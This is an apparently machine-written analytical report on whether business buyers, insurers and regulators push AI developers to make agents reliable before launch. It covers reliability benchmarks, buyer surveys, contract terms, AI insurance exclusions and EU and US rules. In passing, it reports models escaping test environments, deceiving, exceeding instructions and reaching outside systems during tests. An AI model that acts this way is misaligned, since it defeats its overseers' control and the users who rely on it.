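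GPT-6.1 is the closest case in 2026 to a delay for reliability. A business would not want an agent that deceives it or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's safety standard also served its customers' interests. The persistence that made the model better at finishing tasks may also have made it more likely to exceed its instructions. But Jain spoke about safety and alignment, and neither account mentions a customer who had tried the model or refused it.

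### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI said it paused both times because it was alarmed by what its models could do and had done. It was also under pressure. Lawmakers and technical experts were calling for slower development, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Because OpenAI depends on a small number of specialists, the risk of losing them may matter more to it than losing a few customers.

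The US government did not require either pause. Condon reports that in September, when asked about the dangers, Donald Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Competition didn't prevent the pauses, which counts against the strongest version of the second view. OpenAI went ahead with the first pause alone, announcing it a few days after Anthropic had said that its own models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic, whose models had reached outside systems during tests, later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

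Still, OpenAI felt the pressure. In September, Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. In December, OpenAI described its decision to stop as a competitive disadvantage and asked for shared limits on how capable new systems may become, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It had also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a frontier training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI would have had less need for rules that made its rivals pause too if it had found pausing easy.

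### The delays sorted by cause

The table lists the main delays, withdrawals and restrictions, including a few not described above, by the reason on record.

| Product or work | Reason on record | Where the pressure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Fear of the technology and of a race | Developer's own alarm |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Scholars' complaints about false information | Public embarrassment |
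| Bing's chat limits, February 2023 | Disturbing long conversations | Public embarrassment |
| Bard in the European Union, June–July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information | Regulator |
| Gemini's images of people, February–August 2024 | Historically inaccurate pictures | Public embarrassment |
| ChatGPT's voice mode, June–July 2024 | Content filters, quality and computing capacity | Mixed |
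| Recall, June 2024–April 2025 | Security researchers' criticism | Public embarrassment |
| Siri upgrade, from March 2025 | Too many errors | Developer's quality standard |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | Users' complaints and public embarrassment |
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from May 2025 | Too little improvement, according to press reports | Weak capability |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, June–August 2025 | A research addition, then more safety tests | Mixed, then developer's own alarm |
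| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security order | Government |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July–October 2026 | Escapes from test environments, ability in cyberattack | Developer's own alarm, perhaps also staff and politicians |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Ability in cyberattack | Developer's own alarm |
| New ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, September 2026 | Shortage of computing power | Capacity |
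| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception, exceeding instructions | Developer's own alarm |

No documented case was caused by a business buyer's refusal or an insurer's demand. Public embarrassment was the most common cause up to early 2025, and it nearly always led a company to fix or withdraw something that people were already using. The developers' own alarm was the main cause in 2026, and it is the only cause in the table that clearly slowed research as well as products.

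However, the reasons on record come mostly from the companies, which would rather cite their own high standards than admit that a bank tried their model and rejected it. Large customers often test new models privately before launch, and if their complaints led a developer to spend another month on fixes, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Apple's fear of disappointing people shows that a company can build customers' likely reactions into its own standards, even if no customer refuses the product.

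## Whether business buyers can judge reliability and refuse to buy

Outsiders rarely hear about customers' private complaints to developers, so evidence about buyers' influence is mostly indirect. It concerns how much buyers can find out about an agent before relying on it, what they do when it fails, and how much their reaction hurts the developer.

### How researchers measure reliability

Most published scores for AI agents come from running each task once in a fixed setting, so they can't show whether the agent would succeed again tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, in a more demanding way:

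- They ran every task five times with the same instructions to see whether the outcome changed.
- They reworded the instructions in five ways without changing the meaning.
- They made the agent's tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, and separately changed details such as date formats.
- They asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, and compared its answer with the result.
- They had an AI model search the record for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

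The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A buyer who compared agents on all 50 would have relied on a test in which almost half the tasks had errors.

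Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, which is a problem for a business whose customers phrase things in different ways.

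Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate. On the GAIA benchmark, though, they did not get noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a buyer decide which results to check.

The study covers only two benchmarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones it tested. It also uses only five runs per task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and looking perfectly consistent. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because most sets of five are lopsided by chance. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but doesn't remove this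 upward bias.

A business can run the same kind of test on its own work, but somebody has to judge the results. Running each of 200 tasks five times as written and once in each of five rewordings makes 2,000 runs. At 11 minutes per run, judging them would take one person more than 360 hours, and the business would have to repeat the test for the next model.

### The Remote Labor Index

Human judges needed about 11 minutes to evaluate each project in the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

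An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Across the agents tested, judges found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

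This is a large improvement, but a buyer can't do much with the 41.3% figure. The agent might always complete the same 41% of projects and never the others, or it might have a 41% chance of completing each one. In the first case, a buyer could safely give it the projects it can do, but in the second, the buyer would have to supervise it on every project.

The average also mixes very different jobs. In 2025 agents did best at audio editing, image creation, report writing and code for interactive charts. They did badly at jobs that required them to check their own visual work, such as architecture and games. The index leaves out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and back-end software, which the judges could not easily evaluate. A company that wants an agent to answer customers therefore learns almost nothing from the index.

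The score also doesn't distinguish failures that cost the client little from those that cost a lot. A client notices a corrupted file at once, but might start building from a floor plan that doesn't match the sketch. If nobody checks the work, an agent with a 41.3% success rate is worth using only when a failure costs less than about 70% of what a success is worth. But checking for 11 minutes takes far less time than 11.5 hours of professional work, so a client who can recognise bad work that quickly may do well to try the agent first and hire a person if it fails. However, the judges had a professional's version for comparison, which a client would not have.

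### What buyers do when agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Some businesses have become more careful after failures, possibly because of them. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Both asked whether organisations let agents change production systems (the live software that customers and staff use) on the basis of automated tests alone.

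In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either let the agents make certain changes without human approval or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Of the 140 respondents in August, 16% worked for organisations without autonomous agents. That leaves about 118, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of nine percentage points. The sample wasn't random, because VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of self-selected readers and panel members each month. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but the figure also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. Opinion among VentureBeat's readers probably shifted, but it's hard to be confident that opinion among businesses in general changed by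 19 points in one month.

The surveys don't establish why it shifted, but bad experiences are a plausible cause. Among organisations that test agents before deployment, 61% reported that in the previous year at least one agent or AI feature had passed testing and then failed in front of customers.

These buyers were restricting their agents but keeping them. Only 16% of the August respondents had no autonomous agents. Use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which means many buyers were judging AI products with tools from a company that sells them.

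Gartner, a research company, forecast in June 2025 that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last reason is directly about risk, but an agent that keeps failing also costs more and delivers less.

Business buyers' main complaint about AI in 2026 was cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes corporate America as entering "AI sticker shock". It cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A buyer who finds AI too expensive may well move to a cheaper model, even if it makes more mistakes.

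The US Census Bureau offers firmer evidence on adoption because it surveys businesses of all kinds. Its figures, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), show that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that use is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Many businesses are evidently still holding back or getting little from what they bought, but neither source shows how much of this is due to unreliability.

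### The cost of changing models

A buyer that is unhappy with one model can replace it, but doing so often takes weeks of extra engineering. In VentureBeat's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said they had replaced the model in a live application during the past year while keeping the rest of the application (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the change almost effortless.

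The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of these cases. In the other 45%, performance fell, and the company either had to rework the application or went back to the old model. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit how a particular model behaves, and a replacement with better benchmark scores can still behave differently. PayPal fine-tuned a model on its own examples, then cut back on fine-tuning, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

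Analysts disagree about how much these costs keep customers from switching. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is so deeply embedded in companies' software processes that they would keep it even if a rival had a better model. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Both can be right, since a company may send new work to the latest model while keeping its old applications on the model they already use.

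The difficulty of switching models weakens customers' threat to leave after a failure. It also reduces the reward for launching early, because customers who need a month to switch won't all arrive in the first week. But customers can't always stay with a familiar model. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, notes that Anthropic's share prospectus lists the retirement of older models as a business risk. A customer who has spent months making an application dependable may have to start again when the developer retires the model it runs on.

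### Why coding sold before agents were reliable

Programming is the clearest case of buyers adopting agents that still made frequent mistakes. According to PitchBook, Claude Code had 54% of enterprise coding and annualized revenue of $2.5 billion in the first half of 2026. By contrast, business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo.

Programmers can check an agent's work unusually well. They see immediately when code doesn't run, and automated tests catch many other faults within minutes. A colleague can read a change before it goes live, and the team can usually restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

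Checking changes the earlier formula for what a business should pay, in which V is the value of a completed task, L the cost of a failure and r the agent's success rate. Suppose that checking each result costs k and catches a share q of the bad ones, which the buyer throws away at no further cost. The agent is then worth

rV − k − (1 − r)(1 − q)L

per task. The table keeps the earlier values V = $100 and L = $400, and uses k = $10 and q = 95%.

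| Agent's success rate | Value per task without checking | Value per task with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$100 | $42 |
| 80% | $0 | $66 |
| 95% | $75 | $84 |
| 99% | $95 | $89 |

An agent that fails on two tasks in five is already worth buying with good checks, but without them it would do more harm than good. Checking remains worthwhile until the agent succeeds more than about 97% of the time.

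Other kinds of work are harder to check. If a reviewer caught only half the mistakes in a set of contracts, the 80% agent would be worth $30 a task instead of $66. If checking took long enough to cost $60, the agent would be worth $16.

This probably explains only part of the difference in spending. A coding agent may call the model many times to finish one job, and Anthropic charges for that use. Automated tests also make it easier for developers to train models on code, so agents may have become better at coding than at other work.

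### Developers' revenue and investors' money

Buyers' caution has not stopped developers' sales from growing. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an account of its securities filing of 2 November (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the same quarter, VentureBeat's respondents became more reluctant to let agents act alone. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

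Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offers an explanation that supports the view that buyers punish poor products. He writes that Anthropic's models worked less well in practice for a time, that people disliked several versions of Opus, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions the storage of customers' data and a possible seasonal dip.

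If he is right, customers can hurt a developer within months. But they hurt Anthropic for falling behind a rival, and that kind of pressure gives a developer more reason to release a better model quickly. Anthropic had already lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters. In November, Marshall reports, it released Fable 5.2, priced 20% below its predecessor.

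In principle, customers have considerable power over Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has hundreds of thousands of business customers, but the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Anthropic would have good reason to listen if one of those five insisted on another month of testing, but no public evidence shows that any of them has done so.

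Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That averages about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue. The company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Anthropic therefore depends heavily on its customers, but this makes delaying a launch more expensive. To make its customers more dependable, it offers them discounts for multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than its revenue for that quarter.

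Investors can keep a developer going when its customers don't cover its costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so customers paid for about 38% of its spending. Anthropic is closer to supporting itself, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay expenses at the third-quarter level for about two years with no revenue. It also hoped to raise around $100 billion by selling shares, according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

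With that much money, either company could lose many customers over an unreliable model and still afford to train the next one. But investors supply the money because they expect customers to come, and The Straits Times describes them as increasingly nervous about AI spending. The reported plans valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or more, nearly 19 times Sacra's estimate of its annual revenue rate in October. If that ratio held, losing a customer who spent $1 billion a year would reduce the company's value by nearly $19 billion, and winning one would raise it by the same amount. Investors' expectations therefore don't favour a later launch unless customers already do.

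Investors might still worry about a serious accident. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. One is that the company's models will develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, leading to incidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. But companies must disclose such risks before selling shares, and the disclosure doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down.

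### What contracts make developers pay

A contract could make the developer cover a buyer's losses, but standard contracts make it cover very little. In the business terms they published in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied their services "as is", without promising accurate results. Both companies excluded liability for indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data, and generally limited other damages to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

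If a small company pays $2,000 a month for an agent that deletes its database and causes $500,000 in losses, it could recover at most a year's fees, or $24,000, even if none of the exclusions applied. That is less than 5% of the loss, whereas in the earlier example of a month's delay, the developer would wait only if it had to pay for at least 60% of the harm. For an office worker whose use of Claude costs $75 a month, a year's fees come to $900.

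Developers accept much more responsibility for copyright. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output and to pay any damages. Anthropic followed soon afterwards. These promises have exceptions, for instance when the customer supplied the infringing material or knew about the infringement.

This shows that developers will take on a risk that worries their customers. Buyers had no way to inspect the training data, and fear of lawsuits could have put them off. But the developer can estimate copyright risk fairly well, since it chose the data and the same dispute affects many customers at once. The damage from an agent's mistake is harder to predict because it depends on what the customer lets the agent access. A developer that promised to pay for every deleted database would be relying on its customers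 to set up their access controls properly.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, which they rarely publish. Smaller customers have to bear losses from AI failures themselves, insure against them if an insurer will cover them, or prevent them.

### Human checks as a substitute for refusal

Many buyers try to prevent AI failures. When VentureBeat asked in August which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents picked human review, slightly more than picked any other answer. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

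Checking results protects buyers but weakens their demand for reliability. Using the figures in the table above, a buyer who cannot check results would pay nothing for an 80% reliable agent and up to $95 a task for a 99% reliable one. A buyer who can check them would pay up to $66 for the first and $95 for the second, since it could stop checking the better agent. The improvement is therefore worth $95 a task to the buyer who cannot check, but only $29 to the buyer who can. A developer selling to buyers who check can also launch at 80% and start earning immediately, instead of waiting until its agent is more reliable.

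Human checks don't completely remove the pressure on developers to make agents reliable, because reviewers' time is limited. If a reviewer can approve 50 changes a day, the agent can't usefully make 500. A developer that charges by use then loses sales, so it has a strong reason to make its agent dependable enough to need less supervision. But it can keep selling the current version while it makes that improvement in the next one.

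Buyers who cannot check an agent's work in time, such as a hospital that wants it to adjust treatment overnight, may still refuse to buy. But a developer usually sells the same general-purpose model for many kinds of work. Launching it is profitable once enough programmers and other buyers who can catch its mistakes are willing to use it, and the hospital can become a customer later.

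## Whether insurers and regulators demand proof of reliability

A hospital that cannot test an AI agent thoroughly might rely on the judgement of an insurer or regulator. An insurer that must pay for the agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how often they happen, and a regulator can forbid the agent's sale until the developer supplies evidence of its reliability. Either could also protect third parties, whom buyers often have little reason to consider.

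### How insurance could discipline a developer

Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, insured boilers and had its own engineers inspect them regularly. A factory that ignored the engineers' advice risked losing its insurance.

An insurer could treat AI similarly, first by charging less to cover more reliable systems. Suppose a business wants an agent to advise its customers, and one agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim. A fair premium, before the insurer's own costs, is $20,000. For a better agent with a 1% chance, it is $5,000. A business that cannot tell which agent is more reliable can still compare the quotes, and should be willing to pay the developer of the better agent up to $15,000 a year more.

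The insurer can also inspect the agent, or cover it only if the business takes precautions, such as having a person approve large refunds. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the insurer can refuse cover. But a refusal stops a customer from operating only if the customer needs insurance to do so. Airlines must carry liability insurance by law, so an airline that nobody will insure cannot fly, but a business can usually run an AI agent without insurance.

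The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate better than governments, because insurers gather detailed information about risks and lose money when they misjudge them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays to discover a useful precaution cannot stop its rivals from recommending it too, and it can often protect its profits more cheaply by raising prices or excluding the risk.

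Insurance can make developers less careful. If a developer pays the same premium however it behaves, insurance reduces the share of any harm that it bears, which weakens its reason to delay a launch for more tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers could still improve safety at frontier developers, especially for catastrophic risks that developers otherwise neglect, but that this would probably need government help, such as mandatory insurance against catastrophes and support for a specialised insurer.

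### Loss histories and shared failures

An insurer needs a record of past losses to set prices by risk. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses for a year and receives ten claims. The best estimate of the yearly claim rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the businesses switch to a new AI model every four months, the insurer gets only about three claims for each model, and its customers switch again before it has a decent record for the one they are using.

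Insurers have a growing record of AI lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), found that AI-related cases rose nearly elevenfold from 2021 to 2025. But two of the largest categories were patent and copyright disputes, which are of almost no use to an insurer estimating how often an AI agent gives a customer the wrong answer.

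Losses also have to be largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If their agents fail independently, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $140 million. If they all use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault in it leads every business to make a claim, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when that happens.

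Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a single AI provider's mistake. The most successful models are therefore hard to insure partly because so many businesses use them, even if they are usually reliable.

### What the new exclusions remove

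Many American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders for injury or property damage. Until recently these policies usually didn't mention AI, so insurers may have been covering AI risks without pricing them, which they call "silent" cover.

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published forms that let insurers remove generative AI from these policies. Its parent company, Verisk, made them available from January 2026. The three main forms, as Insurance Journal describes them, differ in what they remove:

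- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate kind of policy, which covers a company's products and the work it has completed.

All three of Verisk's generative AI exclusions are optional. They define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition covers such systems however well they work, so the exclusions apply equally to a model that errs once in a million answers and one that errs every day.

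The broadest form applies to any listed injury "arising out of" generative AI. In Rosanes (2026), *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a researcher at Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. No leading court case yet shows how judges will read the wording, and the question will come up often. AI already drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?*

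General liability policies wouldn't have covered many ordinary AI failures anyway. They pay for harm to others, not for the policyholder's own losses, and they commonly exclude lost data. PocketOS would have needed another kind of policy to recover the cost of its deleted database.

An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies more directly to everyday business failures. It is meant for policies that cover professional mistakes, company directors and the managers of pension and benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", and for claims that the policyholder failed to notice AI content from somebody else. An accountancy firm that bought a policy to cover bad advice could lose that cover under this exclusion if an employee copied the advice from a chatbot.

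### How many insurers use them

By 31 July 2026, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state insurance filings, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. New supporting filings peaked at 413 in February. By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's exclusion forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

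That headline overstates the evidence, because a filing allows an insurer to add an exclusion but does not show that it has added one to any policy. One insurer filing in 40 states may also account for 40 records. In 2025, Great American and AIG asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, but AIG told the Financial Times that it had no plans at that time to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

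Some predictions that insurers would quickly adopt the exclusions came from companies that would profit if they did. A founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, expected 95% of insurers to use them immediately. But in September 2026 most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered in Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

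Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that a broad AI exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Lam defended the exclusions, arguing that without them an insurer might refuse to cover the customer at all.

### Whether an exclusion affects the developer

These exclusions are in the buyer's policy, so they remove the buyer's cover without directly affecting the developer. Any pressure on the developer depends on how the buyer responds.

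In principle, an exclusion can make a buyer care more about reliability. In the earlier example, a business with silent cover at a flat premium saves nothing by choosing the agent with the 1% risk, because its insurer pays for either agent's failures. Once the insurer excludes AI, the safer agent saves the business $15,000 a year on average. The business then has a reason to pay for the safer agent, to keep a person checking the answers, or to demand that the developer cover claims arising from the agent's failures, as several developers already do for copyright claims.

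But the business has to know about the exclusion and be able to tell the agents apart. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost cover for AI without realising it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in this claim. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, similarly reports that most brokers' clients have not checked whether they are covered. An exclusion also doesn't tell a buyer the price of insuring each agent, which would have been the most useful information an insurer could provide.

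The effect is weaker still if the business cannot pay the full claim. A firm with $100,000 of assets can lose only that much from a $500,000 claim, so the safer agent saves it $3,000 a year instead of $15,000. The injured party may not recover the other $400,000. An exclusion can therefore leave third parties worse off while putting little pressure on the developer.

### Policies that cover AI failures

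Some insurers cover AI risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in London for losses from chatbots and other tools that perform worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

This policy insures reliability in almost exactly the sense used here, and the insurer has to test the tool to establish its initial accuracy. But the policy covers only a decline from that level. If a chatbot is 85% accurate on the first day and stays there, the buyer has no claim.

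The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. The standard covers areas including reliability, safety and security, and requires an outside audit and repeated technical tests. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance based on this standard for its voice agents, after they had been through thousands of simulated attacks. This is the closest any of these insurers has come to the boiler inspectors' method. The approach gives companies that sell agents a reason to fix faults before a customer finds them.

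Testudo's policy shows why the method may not spread. It covers financial losses, injuries and property damage from AI output, but Independent Agent reported before its launch that it would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits". An insurer that insists on a long inspection may lose customers to one that doesn't, as Abraham and Schwarcz would predict. Testudo also planned to cover only businesses using other companies' AI systems at first, not AI developers.

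Something similar happened with cyber insurance. Insurers sold it after fairly light checks until ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. They then raised prices and began to require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Kenneally warned that insurers could make the same mistake with AI. She also found that standard cyber controls would have made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, so requiring them may not help much.

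The market for the new policies is still too small to discipline frontier developers. When the exclusions arrived, American businesses had no replacement approved by state regulators, according to Rosanes. By contrast, separate cyber policies already existed when ISO removed cyber risks. Specialists can sell AI cover outside the approved market, but most companies have not bought it.

### Whether developers can insure themselves

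A developer's own insurer could influence the developer more directly, by asking for test results before a launch and charging more for an early one. This would work only if the developer bought a lot of insurance, and frontier developers apparently cannot get enough.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though a person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure was far below the claims the company might face in court. Anthropic had just agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case. According to the same report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating a "captive", an insurance company that it would own.

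A captive insurer can be a sensible way for a developer to save for losses, but because the developer owns it, it can't serve as an independent inspector. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that any compulsory scheme forbid developers from relying on captives. It says an insurer that several developers own together would be better. Each developer would have to help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect the others' work.

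Insurers' reluctance to cover frontier AI developers hasn't visibly delayed a launch. The frontier AI laws in Europe, California and New York don't require developers to carry insurance, and investors have given developers enough money to launch without it. Anthropic's cash and available credit alone are nearly 500 times OpenAI's reported insurance coverage.

### What regulators require before release

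Unlike an insurer, a regulator can make its refusal binding. What a regulator achieves depends on the evidence it requires. A rule may require a product to work dependably, the developer to publish information, or the developer to prevent catastrophes. Most rules for frontier AI concern the last two.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to demanding reliability. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. A company that provides such a system must make it appropriately accurate and robust, keep it consistently so throughout its life, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The company must also have the system assessed against the rules before selling it, though in many cases it may do the assessment itself.

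These duties, the only major AI rules that directly require reliability, were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and EU lawmakers took up the proposal the following year. The postponement moves the start to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

They also fall mainly on the company that builds the hiring or credit tool, which is often a customer of the frontier developer. Developers of the underlying general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025 and which the Commission could enforce with fines from August 2026. Every developer must document its model and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A company building a hiring tool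 can use the information to choose a better model, but the Act doesn't require the model itself to meet any particular level of accuracy. Judging by Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule that falls on the customer could even leave the developer with less reason to make its model reliable.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that published late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now risk a penalty. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the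 third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite political opposition to stricter rules. This approach lets developers choose most of their own standards, so publication helps only if someone reads the framework and can act on it. A buyer or insurer could do so, but the frameworks cover catastrophic risks rather than everyday reliability.

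California defines a catastrophe as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July text of a federal bill uses the same thresholds (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If a faulty agent did $50,000 of damage at each of 10,000 businesses on the same morning, the $500 million total would be a commercial disaster but only half the damage threshold.

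### Federal promises and proposals

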